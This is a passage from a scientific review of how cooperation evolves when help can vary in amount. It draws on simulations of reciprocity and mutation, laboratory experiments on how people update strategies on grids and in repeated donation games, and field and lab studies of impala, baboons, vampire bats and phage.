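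In Le and Boyd's simulations, the result ranged from a stable mixture of cooperative strategies to a complete collapse of cooperation, depending on how much mutations varied. A cost that curves upwards made it harder for cooperation both to invade and to last. Cooperation is harder to maintain because, if the cost of full help is the same but rises quadratically, the last small portion costs twice as much per unit as it would with a linear cost, so a player saves more by holding it back. The effect on invasion is more surprising, because with a quadratic cost the first small portions cost very little.

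André and Day's own results partly narrow the gap. Many rules lead to the same agreement as perfect reciprocity, so selection doesn't favor one over another while everyone cooperates. In simulations that allowed several strategies to coexist, such rules spread by chance, which let defectors spread too. Perfect reciprocity then regained its advantage because defectors were present, and it survived at an intermediate frequency in the long run.

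*Super-additive cooperation* examined this weakness on a larger scale and found no such recovery. Efferson and colleagues simulated 40 groups of 24 individuals, with 8 or 16 members of each group migrating every generation. Pairs within a group played a sequential game in which one player transferred any part of an endowment to its partner, who then decided how much to transfer back. Both transfers doubled in value. Each pair played 100 or 1,000 times, with new endowments every time.

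A strategy consisted of an opening transfer and a response to the partner's latest transfer. In the simplest version, a single number described the response. Players could match what they received, give more, or give less. With these strategies, cooperation evolved and persisted under a wide range of conditions.

Cooperative strategies still invaded but never persisted when two numbers described a player's response, one for receiving nothing and one for receiving a full transfer. They failed to persist even when everyone started as a perfect reciprocator with the highest possible opening transfer. Raising the number of interactions from 100 to 1,000 had little effect, and cooperation stayed very low even when transfers quadrupled in value instead of doubling.

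The extra number allowed what Efferson and colleagues call ambiguous reciprocity, in which a player gives more than it received after a low transfer and less after a high one. Such a rule can profit, but not against every resident rule. Suppose the residents all use the escalating rule 0.2 + 0.8y, so that they transfer everything to each other and earn 1 each per interaction. A mutant with the ambiguous rule 0.2 + 0.6y would settle at giving 0.62 to a resident and receiving 0.69. It would fail because it would earn only 0.77.

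If the residents instead use 0.7 + 0.3y, they still transfer everything to each other and earn 1 each, but the same mutant now gives 0.76, receives 0.93 and earns 1.10. A mutant that gives less does better than the residents when their responsiveness is below one half, the ratio of cost to benefit when transfers double.

As long as everyone cooperates fully, selection hardly acts on the difference between 0.2 + 0.8y and 0.7 + 0.3y. The population can therefore drift from the first rule, which is safe, to the second, which is vulnerable. The ambiguous rule 0.2 + 0.6y can exploit the vulnerable rule. A complete defector could too, but defectors earn nothing from each other, while two players with the ambiguous rule settle at transfers of 0.5. A small mutation can also turn an escalating rule into an ambiguous one by lowering its response to a full transfer. In the simulations, ambiguous strategies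 invaded and then lost out to de-escalating ones, which reduced cooperation.

These results are closer to Wahl and Nowak's cycles than to André and Day's prediction. Wahl and Nowak's strategies already included ambiguous reciprocity, because an opening offer, an intercept and a slope are enough to describe it. The shape of the payoffs explains part of the disagreement with André and Day. When transfers are doubled and the maximum transfer is 1, any responsiveness above one half protects full cooperation, so rules can drift over a wide range. If the benefit levels off and the best investment is below the maximum, only a responsiveness of exactly 1 is stable at that investment.

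Efferson and colleagues conclude that intuitions from the repeated two-strategy game do not carry over to cooperation that varies continuously. In the two-strategy game, a player who remembers only its partner's last move and does not act at random has four response rules: always cooperate, always defect, copy the move or do the opposite. With graded transfers, the same short memory allows an unlimited number of rules. The contrast is less sharp if players in the two-strategy game can cooperate with a probability between 0 and 1. Efferson and colleagues also note that longer memories can undermine cooperation in the two-strategy game.

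Cooperation often lasted when groups competed with each other and players within each group met repeatedly. Differences between groups accounted for only about 4 to 7 per cent of the variation in strategies, but this was enough to protect cooperative groups from drift and ambiguous reciprocity. When partners met only once, competition between groups supported cooperation only if migration was low, the richer group nearly always won, and players migrated before they played.

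### What mistakes do to a relationship

Mistakes are a particular problem for perfect reciprocators, because copying a partner does not bring the pair back to the efficient level of investment. André and Day therefore considered players who change their investment by a fraction γ of the difference between it and their partner's last investment. A player with γ = 1 follows the mirror rule, and a player with γ = 0.1 adjusts slowly.

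If players know their own investments but sometimes misjudge their partner's, each mistake shifts the pair's average investment by γ/2 times the size of the mistake. Suppose players make one such mistake per round, and the mistakes have a standard deviation of 0.1. After 100 rounds, the standard deviation of the average investment is 0.5 for mirror players (γ = 1) but only 0.05 for players with γ = 0.1.

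A player that adjusts slowly loses more to a defector. In the running example, a mirror player gives a defector 2.44 in total, while a player with γ = 0.1 gives 24.4 before its help runs out. André and Day expect selection to balance the two risks. Neither rule stops the drift completely. To stop it, players would have to give more than they received whenever investment was too low, and a defector could exploit that.

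Models differ on how much errors matter. Wahl and Nowak found an error rate above which cooperation cannot emerge, while Le and Boyd found that errors made the cooperative equilibrium neither more nor less vulnerable. In Le and Boyd's model, selection favours generosity because it raises contributions to the most efficient level, not because it corrects errors.

In the repeated two-strategy game, mistakes can help cooperation by exposing differences between cooperative strategies that otherwise behave identically. Selection can then act on those differences, and drift matters less. Efferson and colleagues tested whether this also happens with graded transfers by letting actual transfers vary around the intended amount. Cooperation still failed when strategies were flexible enough for ambiguous reciprocity. The simplest strategies had sustained cooperation without mistakes, but with mistakes,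 cooperative players invaded so slowly that repeated interactions alone could not support cooperation even over long periods.

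## Experiments with people and observations of animals

Modellers have to assume a rule for how players choose and change their investments. Laboratory experiments can test such rules on people. Observations can show whether animals vary how much they help, and whether they help more as they get to know a partner.

### Two options against many

With linear benefits and costs, cooperation between simulated players breaks down at about the same benefit-to-cost ratio whether they can choose between two levels of investment or many. Experiments on people have produced conflicting results on whether the number of levels affects cooperation.

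Gangadharan and Nikiforakis (2009), in *Does the size of the action set matter for cooperation?*, ran a public goods game in which some people could put either all or none of their endowment into a shared pot, while others had ten options. Groups of four cooperated more with two options. Arlegi, Benito-Ostolaza and Osés-Eraso (2020), in *Participation in and provision of public goods*, report that 24 per cent of choices were cooperative with two options and 12 per cent with the larger set. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, add that the difference appeared only in the early rounds, and that pairs behaved alike in both versions.

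These percentages depend on how a cooperative choice was defined. With two options it meant contributing everything, but with the larger set it meant contributing more than half. Someone who contributed 40 per cent in every round would count as never cooperating, so the figures don't show that people contributed less in total.

Arlegi and colleagues measured how many people contributed and how much they gave. Each of their 128 participants played ten rounds in a group of four, with 12 points to keep or contribute in each round. Each contributed point returned half a point to every member of the group, including the contributor. The contributor therefore lost half a point, and the other three gained 1.5 points between them. The four versions of the game differed only in the contributions they allowed: any amount up to 12; 0, 4, 8 or 12; 0, 6 or 12; and 0 or 12.

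More people contributed something when they could give less than half of their points. The probability of contributing was about 16 percentage points lower with three options, and 24 lower with two, than when people could choose any amount. It was hardly different with four options, where the smallest possible contribution was a third of their points. Total contributions did not differ significantly between the four versions, starting at around 60 per cent of the maximum and ending at around 30 per cent in each. The people who contributed gave more when small amounts were unavailable.

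In Arlegi and colleagues' experiment, 44 per cent of choices were cooperative by Gangadharan and Nikiforakis's definition when people had two options, and 39 per cent were when they had a free choice. Gangadharan and Nikiforakis found a much larger gap. But Arlegi and colleagues had only eight groups in each version, so they could have missed a moderate difference in total contributions.

Graded choice can also raise cooperation. Camera, Kim and Rojo Arjona (2022), in *Choice Flexibility and Long-Run Cooperation*, had 384 students take turns helping. A donor chose an effort from 0 to 6 and gave up that many points, and full effort gave the recipient 15 points. The players then swapped roles. They sometimes stayed with one partner and at other times met random, anonymous members of a group of 12. In the large groups, players learned only the average effort after each period, so they could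 not reward or punish individuals.

One version allowed only efforts of 0 and 6. The others allowed 13 levels, and the benefit of a partial effort varied:

| Version | Benefit from an effort of 1.5 | Average effort among strangers | Average effort in fixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | Not available | 44% | 81% |
| 13 levels, constant return | 3.75 | 58% | 83% |
| 13 levels, most of the benefit comes early | 8.25 | 62% | 83% |
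| 13 levels, much of the benefit comes late | 2.25 | 43% | 70% |

The first two rows differ only in the number of levels. Among strangers, the increase from 44 to 58 per cent is suggestive but not quite significant (p = 0.06). The evidence is stronger when a small effort provides much of the benefit (p = 0.004), as it does with a saturating benefit function. None of the changes in fixed pairs was significant.

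The additional levels mainly attracted people who would otherwise have given nothing. In the two versions where cooperation rose, strangers were about 20 percentage points less likely to choose zero effort in the first period. The probability of choosing full effort did not change significantly.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann found the opposite effect. Their 142 participants played in groups of two to nine and could change their choices at any moment. Games ended at random, after a minute on average. In half of the sessions, participants chose between two options. In the other half, they set a slider anywhere between full defection and full cooperation, with payoffs from the interpolation formula. In one of the three games, a donation game with a benefit of twice the cost, the slider lowered cooperation among pairs by about 25 percentage points halfway through the session, according to their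 regression. In groups of nine it made almost no difference, because people with two options seldom cooperated either.

Two opposing effects of intermediate options explain part of this evidence. People who would otherwise defect can give a little, but people who would otherwise cooperate fully can give less. Arlegi and colleagues found that these effects roughly cancelled out. In Camera and colleagues' experiment with strangers, the first effect was larger. On the simulated lattice, graded choice likewise helps at low investments and hurts at high ones.

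This doesn't explain why, among pairs, a slider was so harmful in one experiment when 13 levels did no significant harm in another. The two designs also differed in timing. Camera and colleagues' donors took turns, so the first donor could set an example. Players with a slider could move it whenever they liked, and both had to stay near full cooperation at the same time.

### Do people copy their best neighbour?

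In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) replaced simulated players with human ones. They divided 400 biology students into groups of 16 and arranged each group on a virtual 4 × 4 grid whose opposite edges joined. For 25 rounds, every student chose either to cooperate or to defect with all four neighbours, and then saw how those neighbours had scored. Cooperating cost €0.10 per neighbour and gave that neighbour €0.30. The neighbours stayed the same in 15 groups, while in the other ten the researchers reshuffled everyone after each round.

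At first, 62 per cent of the choices with fixed neighbours matched best-neighbour copying. A player choosing at random between two options would match it half the time, so Traulsen and colleagues fitted a model in which players either copy their best neighbour or choose at random. The fit implies that about 76 per cent of the first choices were random and 24 per cent were copied. By the last round, the random share had fallen to about 30 per cent.

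"Random" here includes any choice made for reasons outside the model. Even so, players changed their behaviour surprisingly often when they had nobody different to copy. Defectors surrounded by defectors switched to cooperation 25 per cent of the time, and cooperators surrounded by cooperators defected 28 per cent of the time, though the second figure comes from only 45 cases. In the 1999 lattice simulation, only 1 per cent of players mutated in each generation, and most of those changed their investment only slightly.

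Players were more likely to copy a neighbour who had earned more, but the probability rose only gradually with the difference in earnings. In the simplest fit, a player had about a 65 per cent chance of switching to the choice of a neighbour who had earned €0.50 more. If the neighbour had earned only one cent more, the chance was 50.3 per cent, almost the same as for a tie. If players always copied their most successful neighbour, the chance would be 100 per cent in both cases.

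Cooperation started at about 70 per cent and declined similarly with fixed and reshuffled neighbours. This is limited evidence against spatial models because the benefit was only three times the cost. With four neighbours, best-neighbour copying needs a ratio above about four to sustain cooperation. Under death-birth updating, the required ratio on a 4 × 4 grid is seven after correcting for the small population. The experiment is therefore more informative about how people change their choices than about whether a lattice can sustain cooperation.

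Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, reanalysed the individual decisions of these 400 players. The players updated their strategies in the same way whether they kept the same neighbours or got new ones, and the popular copying rules did not describe this updating.

Larger populations have given similar results. *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* reports an experiment on a 13 × 13 lattice that followed Nowak and May's simulations as closely as possible. More than 70 per cent of the players' actions could be read as copying the best neighbour, but players again had only two actions to choose from. When the researchers simulated best-neighbour copying with the same lattice and payoffs, cooperation either vanished or ended up close to 100 per cent, depending on the starting pattern, and never settled at the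 level they had observed in people.

The largest test involved 1,229 people, about half of them on a lattice and half on a network where some players had many more links than others. In *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) found the same level of cooperation on both. People were more likely to cooperate if many of their neighbours had done so in the previous round, and if they had done so themselves. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues conclude that people respond to their neighbours' actions and ignore their neighbours' earnings.

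In *Do people imitate when making decisions?* (2020), Grujić and Lenaerts tested that conclusion by hiding earnings from some players. They had 144 people play 50 rounds on 4 × 4 grids. Eighty saw their neighbours' choices and earnings, and 64 saw only the choices. Cooperation fell from about 50 per cent to about 30 per cent within ten rounds in both groups, and its distribution across players did not differ significantly between them. But people who could see earnings were more likely to copy a neighbour who had earned more, especially if the difference was large.

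In this experiment, copying worked against cooperation because defectors earned more than cooperators. When earnings were visible, the odds of cooperating were about 28 per cent lower, according to a regression on individual choices. The regression overstates the certainty of this effect because it treats choices as independent, although each person made 50 of them and participants influenced one another. The evidence that large differences in earnings prompt some copying is more convincing than the 28 per cent estimate.

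Grujić and Lenaerts had expected more cooperation, between 45 and 60 per cent, because the benefit was five times the cost and each player had four neighbours, which satisfies the rule b/c > k. But that rule applies to large populations. With 16 players the required ratio is again seven, so the low cooperation does not contradict the theory. They point out that the payoffs in Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues' much larger experiment also met the condition. There the correction for population size is too small to matter, so the copying rule is the more likely reason for the failure.

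### What carries over to graded investment

All these grid experiments used two strategies. In a graded game, neighbours' earnings often differ only slightly, and under best-neighbour copying the highest earner is always copied, however small its lead. If people respond to earnings as gradually as Traulsen and colleagues' players did, such small differences would hardly affect whom they copy. The fact that investment rises under best-neighbour copying is therefore weak evidence about what people would do.

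Weak-selection theory doesn't fit the players' behaviour well either. Traulsen and colleagues caution that its results don't always apply, because earnings influenced their players too strongly. Some of Hauert and Doebeli's simulations used noisy copying at an intermediate selection strength, which is closer to what the players did. But a quarter of the players changed their minds unprompted, and those simulations did not include unprompted changes at that rate.

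It is unclear how large these spontaneous changes would be with graded investment. In a two-strategy experiment, players can only switch completely between cooperating and defecting, so they cannot try being slightly more or less generous. With a slider, they might make small adjustments, which would disturb clusters much less, or they might still make large jumps.

Suppose people reciprocate by moving their investments towards those of their neighbours, regardless of earnings. If every player on a grid adopted the average of its neighbours' investments, the differences between players would shrink but the population's average would stay the same. Average investment therefore could not rise from nearly nothing or settle at a level that depends on benefits and costs. If people gave slightly less than the average they saw, the population's average would fall.

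A graded experiment on a grid would be a better test of copying. With 13 levels, a player who chose at random would seldom match the best neighbour. Researchers could also see whether players move only part of the way towards a successful neighbour, as in the models of Szolnoki and Chen and of Jiménez and colleagues, which a choice between two options cannot show. The experiment would have to be long, though, because investment in the lattice simulations took 2,000 to 3,000 generations to settle, and these volunteers played only 25 or 50 rounds.

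None of this affects the biological interpretation, in which a successful individual's offspring take over a neighbouring site. Experiments on students cannot show whether the outcome of competition between neighbours is certain or depends on chance, because that is a matter of survival and reproduction.

### Raising investment with a partner

In 2003 Roberts and Renwick tested whether people follow the raise-the-stakes rule, using a repeated dilemma with variable donations. Van den Bergh and Dewitte report in *The robustness of the "Raise-The-Stakes" strategy* that participants increased their donations over successive rounds when the partner reciprocated, as the rule predicts. But they opened with considerably more than the minimum, without the cautious first offer that protects a raise-the-stakes player from defectors.

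Van den Bergh and Dewitte then asked how such trusting players cope with a partner who cheats slightly. In their 2006 study, 57 students played ten-round games, with 10 coins to keep or donate in each round. The experimenters doubled every donated coin. Participants thought they were playing against each other, but the partner was a computer program that donated six coins in the first round. In some games it then matched the participant's last donation, and in others it always gave one coin less.

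Participants gave more over time to the matching partner and less to the undercutting one. The average correlation between round number and donation, on a transformed scale, was 0.57 with the matching partner and −0.71 with the undercutting one. Van den Bergh and Dewitte chose correlations because they show how consistently donations rose or fell. A correlation doesn't measure the size of the change, so a player whose donations rose from six coins to seven could have as high a correlation as one whose donations rose from two to ten.

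The undercutting program failed to exploit people. Participants earned an average of 131.9 coins against it, and it earned 131.1, which is not a significant difference. Van den Bergh and Dewitte conclude that raising the stakes is robust because people switch to something like tit-for-tat when a partner cheats.

This protection reduced participants' earnings. The undercutting partner still gave one more coin for every extra coin it received, and each coin it gave was worth two to the participant. Someone who donated all 10 coins in every round would have earned 174 in total, 42 more than the average player, although the program would have earned even more. Participants did not know the program's rule, so they could not calculate this. Their behaviour nevertheless suggests that people respond to getting less than they gave, even when giving more would earn them more. Models in which players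 change their investments only according to their own payoffs leave out this response.

In half of the games, a message warned participants that a faulty connection might garble some choices. The warning made them less inclined to raise their donations, whichever partner they had. The effect was modest but significant. Participants might instead have forgiven a small shortfall as a possible accident, and in theory such generosity helps partners recover from mistakes. Because no choice was actually changed, the experiment tested only how people respond to the expectation of mistakes.

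Investment seems to rise less readily when neither partner is programmed to match the other. In Martínez-Martínez and Normann's experiment, people with a slider could have started at a low level and moved up together, but they rarely did. Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute this to too few players being willing to make the first sacrifice. A computer that matches every increase removes that obstacle, so experiments that use one can show how people respond to reciprocity, but not how often two people would establish it by themselves.

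### Impala, baboons and vampire bats

Benjamin and Lynette Hart described in 1992 how impala take turns grooming each other's heads and necks in short bouts. Partners gave and received nearly equal numbers of bouts in an encounter, which is good evidence that help varies in amount and that partners match each other. An encounter could be a single graded investment, or it could be a series of decisions about whether to give one more bout, which is closer to a repeated two-strategy game with small stakes. The evidence fits either interpretation. In both, an animal that stops early gains little, because its partner can stop too.

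In 2000, Louise Barrett and colleagues tested the raise-the-stakes rule by observing grooming among wild female chacma baboons. Their paper, "Female baboons do not raise the stakes but they give as good as they get", reported that females matched the grooming they received but didn't increase it over time.

Gerald Carter and colleagues reported a different result with vampire bats in 2020. They brought together captive bats that had never met and followed them for 15 months, recording who groomed whom and who regurgitated blood for a hungry companion. A bat gives up little by grooming another, but much more by sharing a meal. New partners increased their grooming first, and some pairs later began sharing food.

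Much of the disagreement comes from differences in study design. Raise-the-stakes is a rule for partners who begin as strangers. Female baboons in a troop already know each other, so any escalation may have happened long before the observers arrived. Carter and colleagues observed relationships between bats from the beginning, so their study is the better test of escalation. But the bats moved from grooming to feeding, which demands more of the giver, whereas the rule describes growing amounts of the same kind of help. The order of events also fits other explanations, such as bats grooming more, and later feeding, whichever companions they had come to tolerate.

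Neither study measured how much an extra minute of grooming or an extra mouthful of blood changed survival or reproduction. Without those measurements, we cannot draw the benefit and cost functions or say whether the animals invest more or less than the efficient level. Both studies also observed how individuals behave during their lives, whereas the lattice models predict how an inherited level of investment changes over generations.

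### Evolution in a network of cultures

Microbes reproduce fast enough for researchers to watch them evolve. Many experiments on microbial cooperation mix one strain that produces a shared substance with another that does not, which makes them two-strategy experiments. A study of viruses that infect bacteria comes closer to the graded game.

In 2006 Benjamin Kerr and colleagues grew the bacterium *Escherichia coli* and T4, a virus that kills it, in a large network of small separate cultures, and moved samples between cultures at intervals. Viruses could migrate only to nearby cultures in one treatment and to any culture in another. The cooperative and selfish variants arose by mutation during the experiment and were not supplied by the researchers.

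Prudent viruses produced more offspring than rapacious ones when each type had a culture to itself, but lost when the two shared one. A virus that holds back therefore leaves more hosts for the viruses around it. Rapacious viruses evolved when migration was unrestricted, and prudent ones dominated when it was local. The models show the same contrast between well-mixed populations and those in which individuals interact with their neighbours.

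The experiment is only loosely comparable to the Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma. Restraint could vary by degrees, but Kerr and colleagues grouped the viruses into two types and did not estimate the benefit and cost of each level of restraint. A prudent virus also gets a share of the hosts it spares, whereas an investor in the dilemma gets nothing back from its own investment. Cultures that lost their viruses or bacteria could be recolonised from others, so the experiment resembles Ispolatov and colleagues' competing groups at least as much as single players on a grid.
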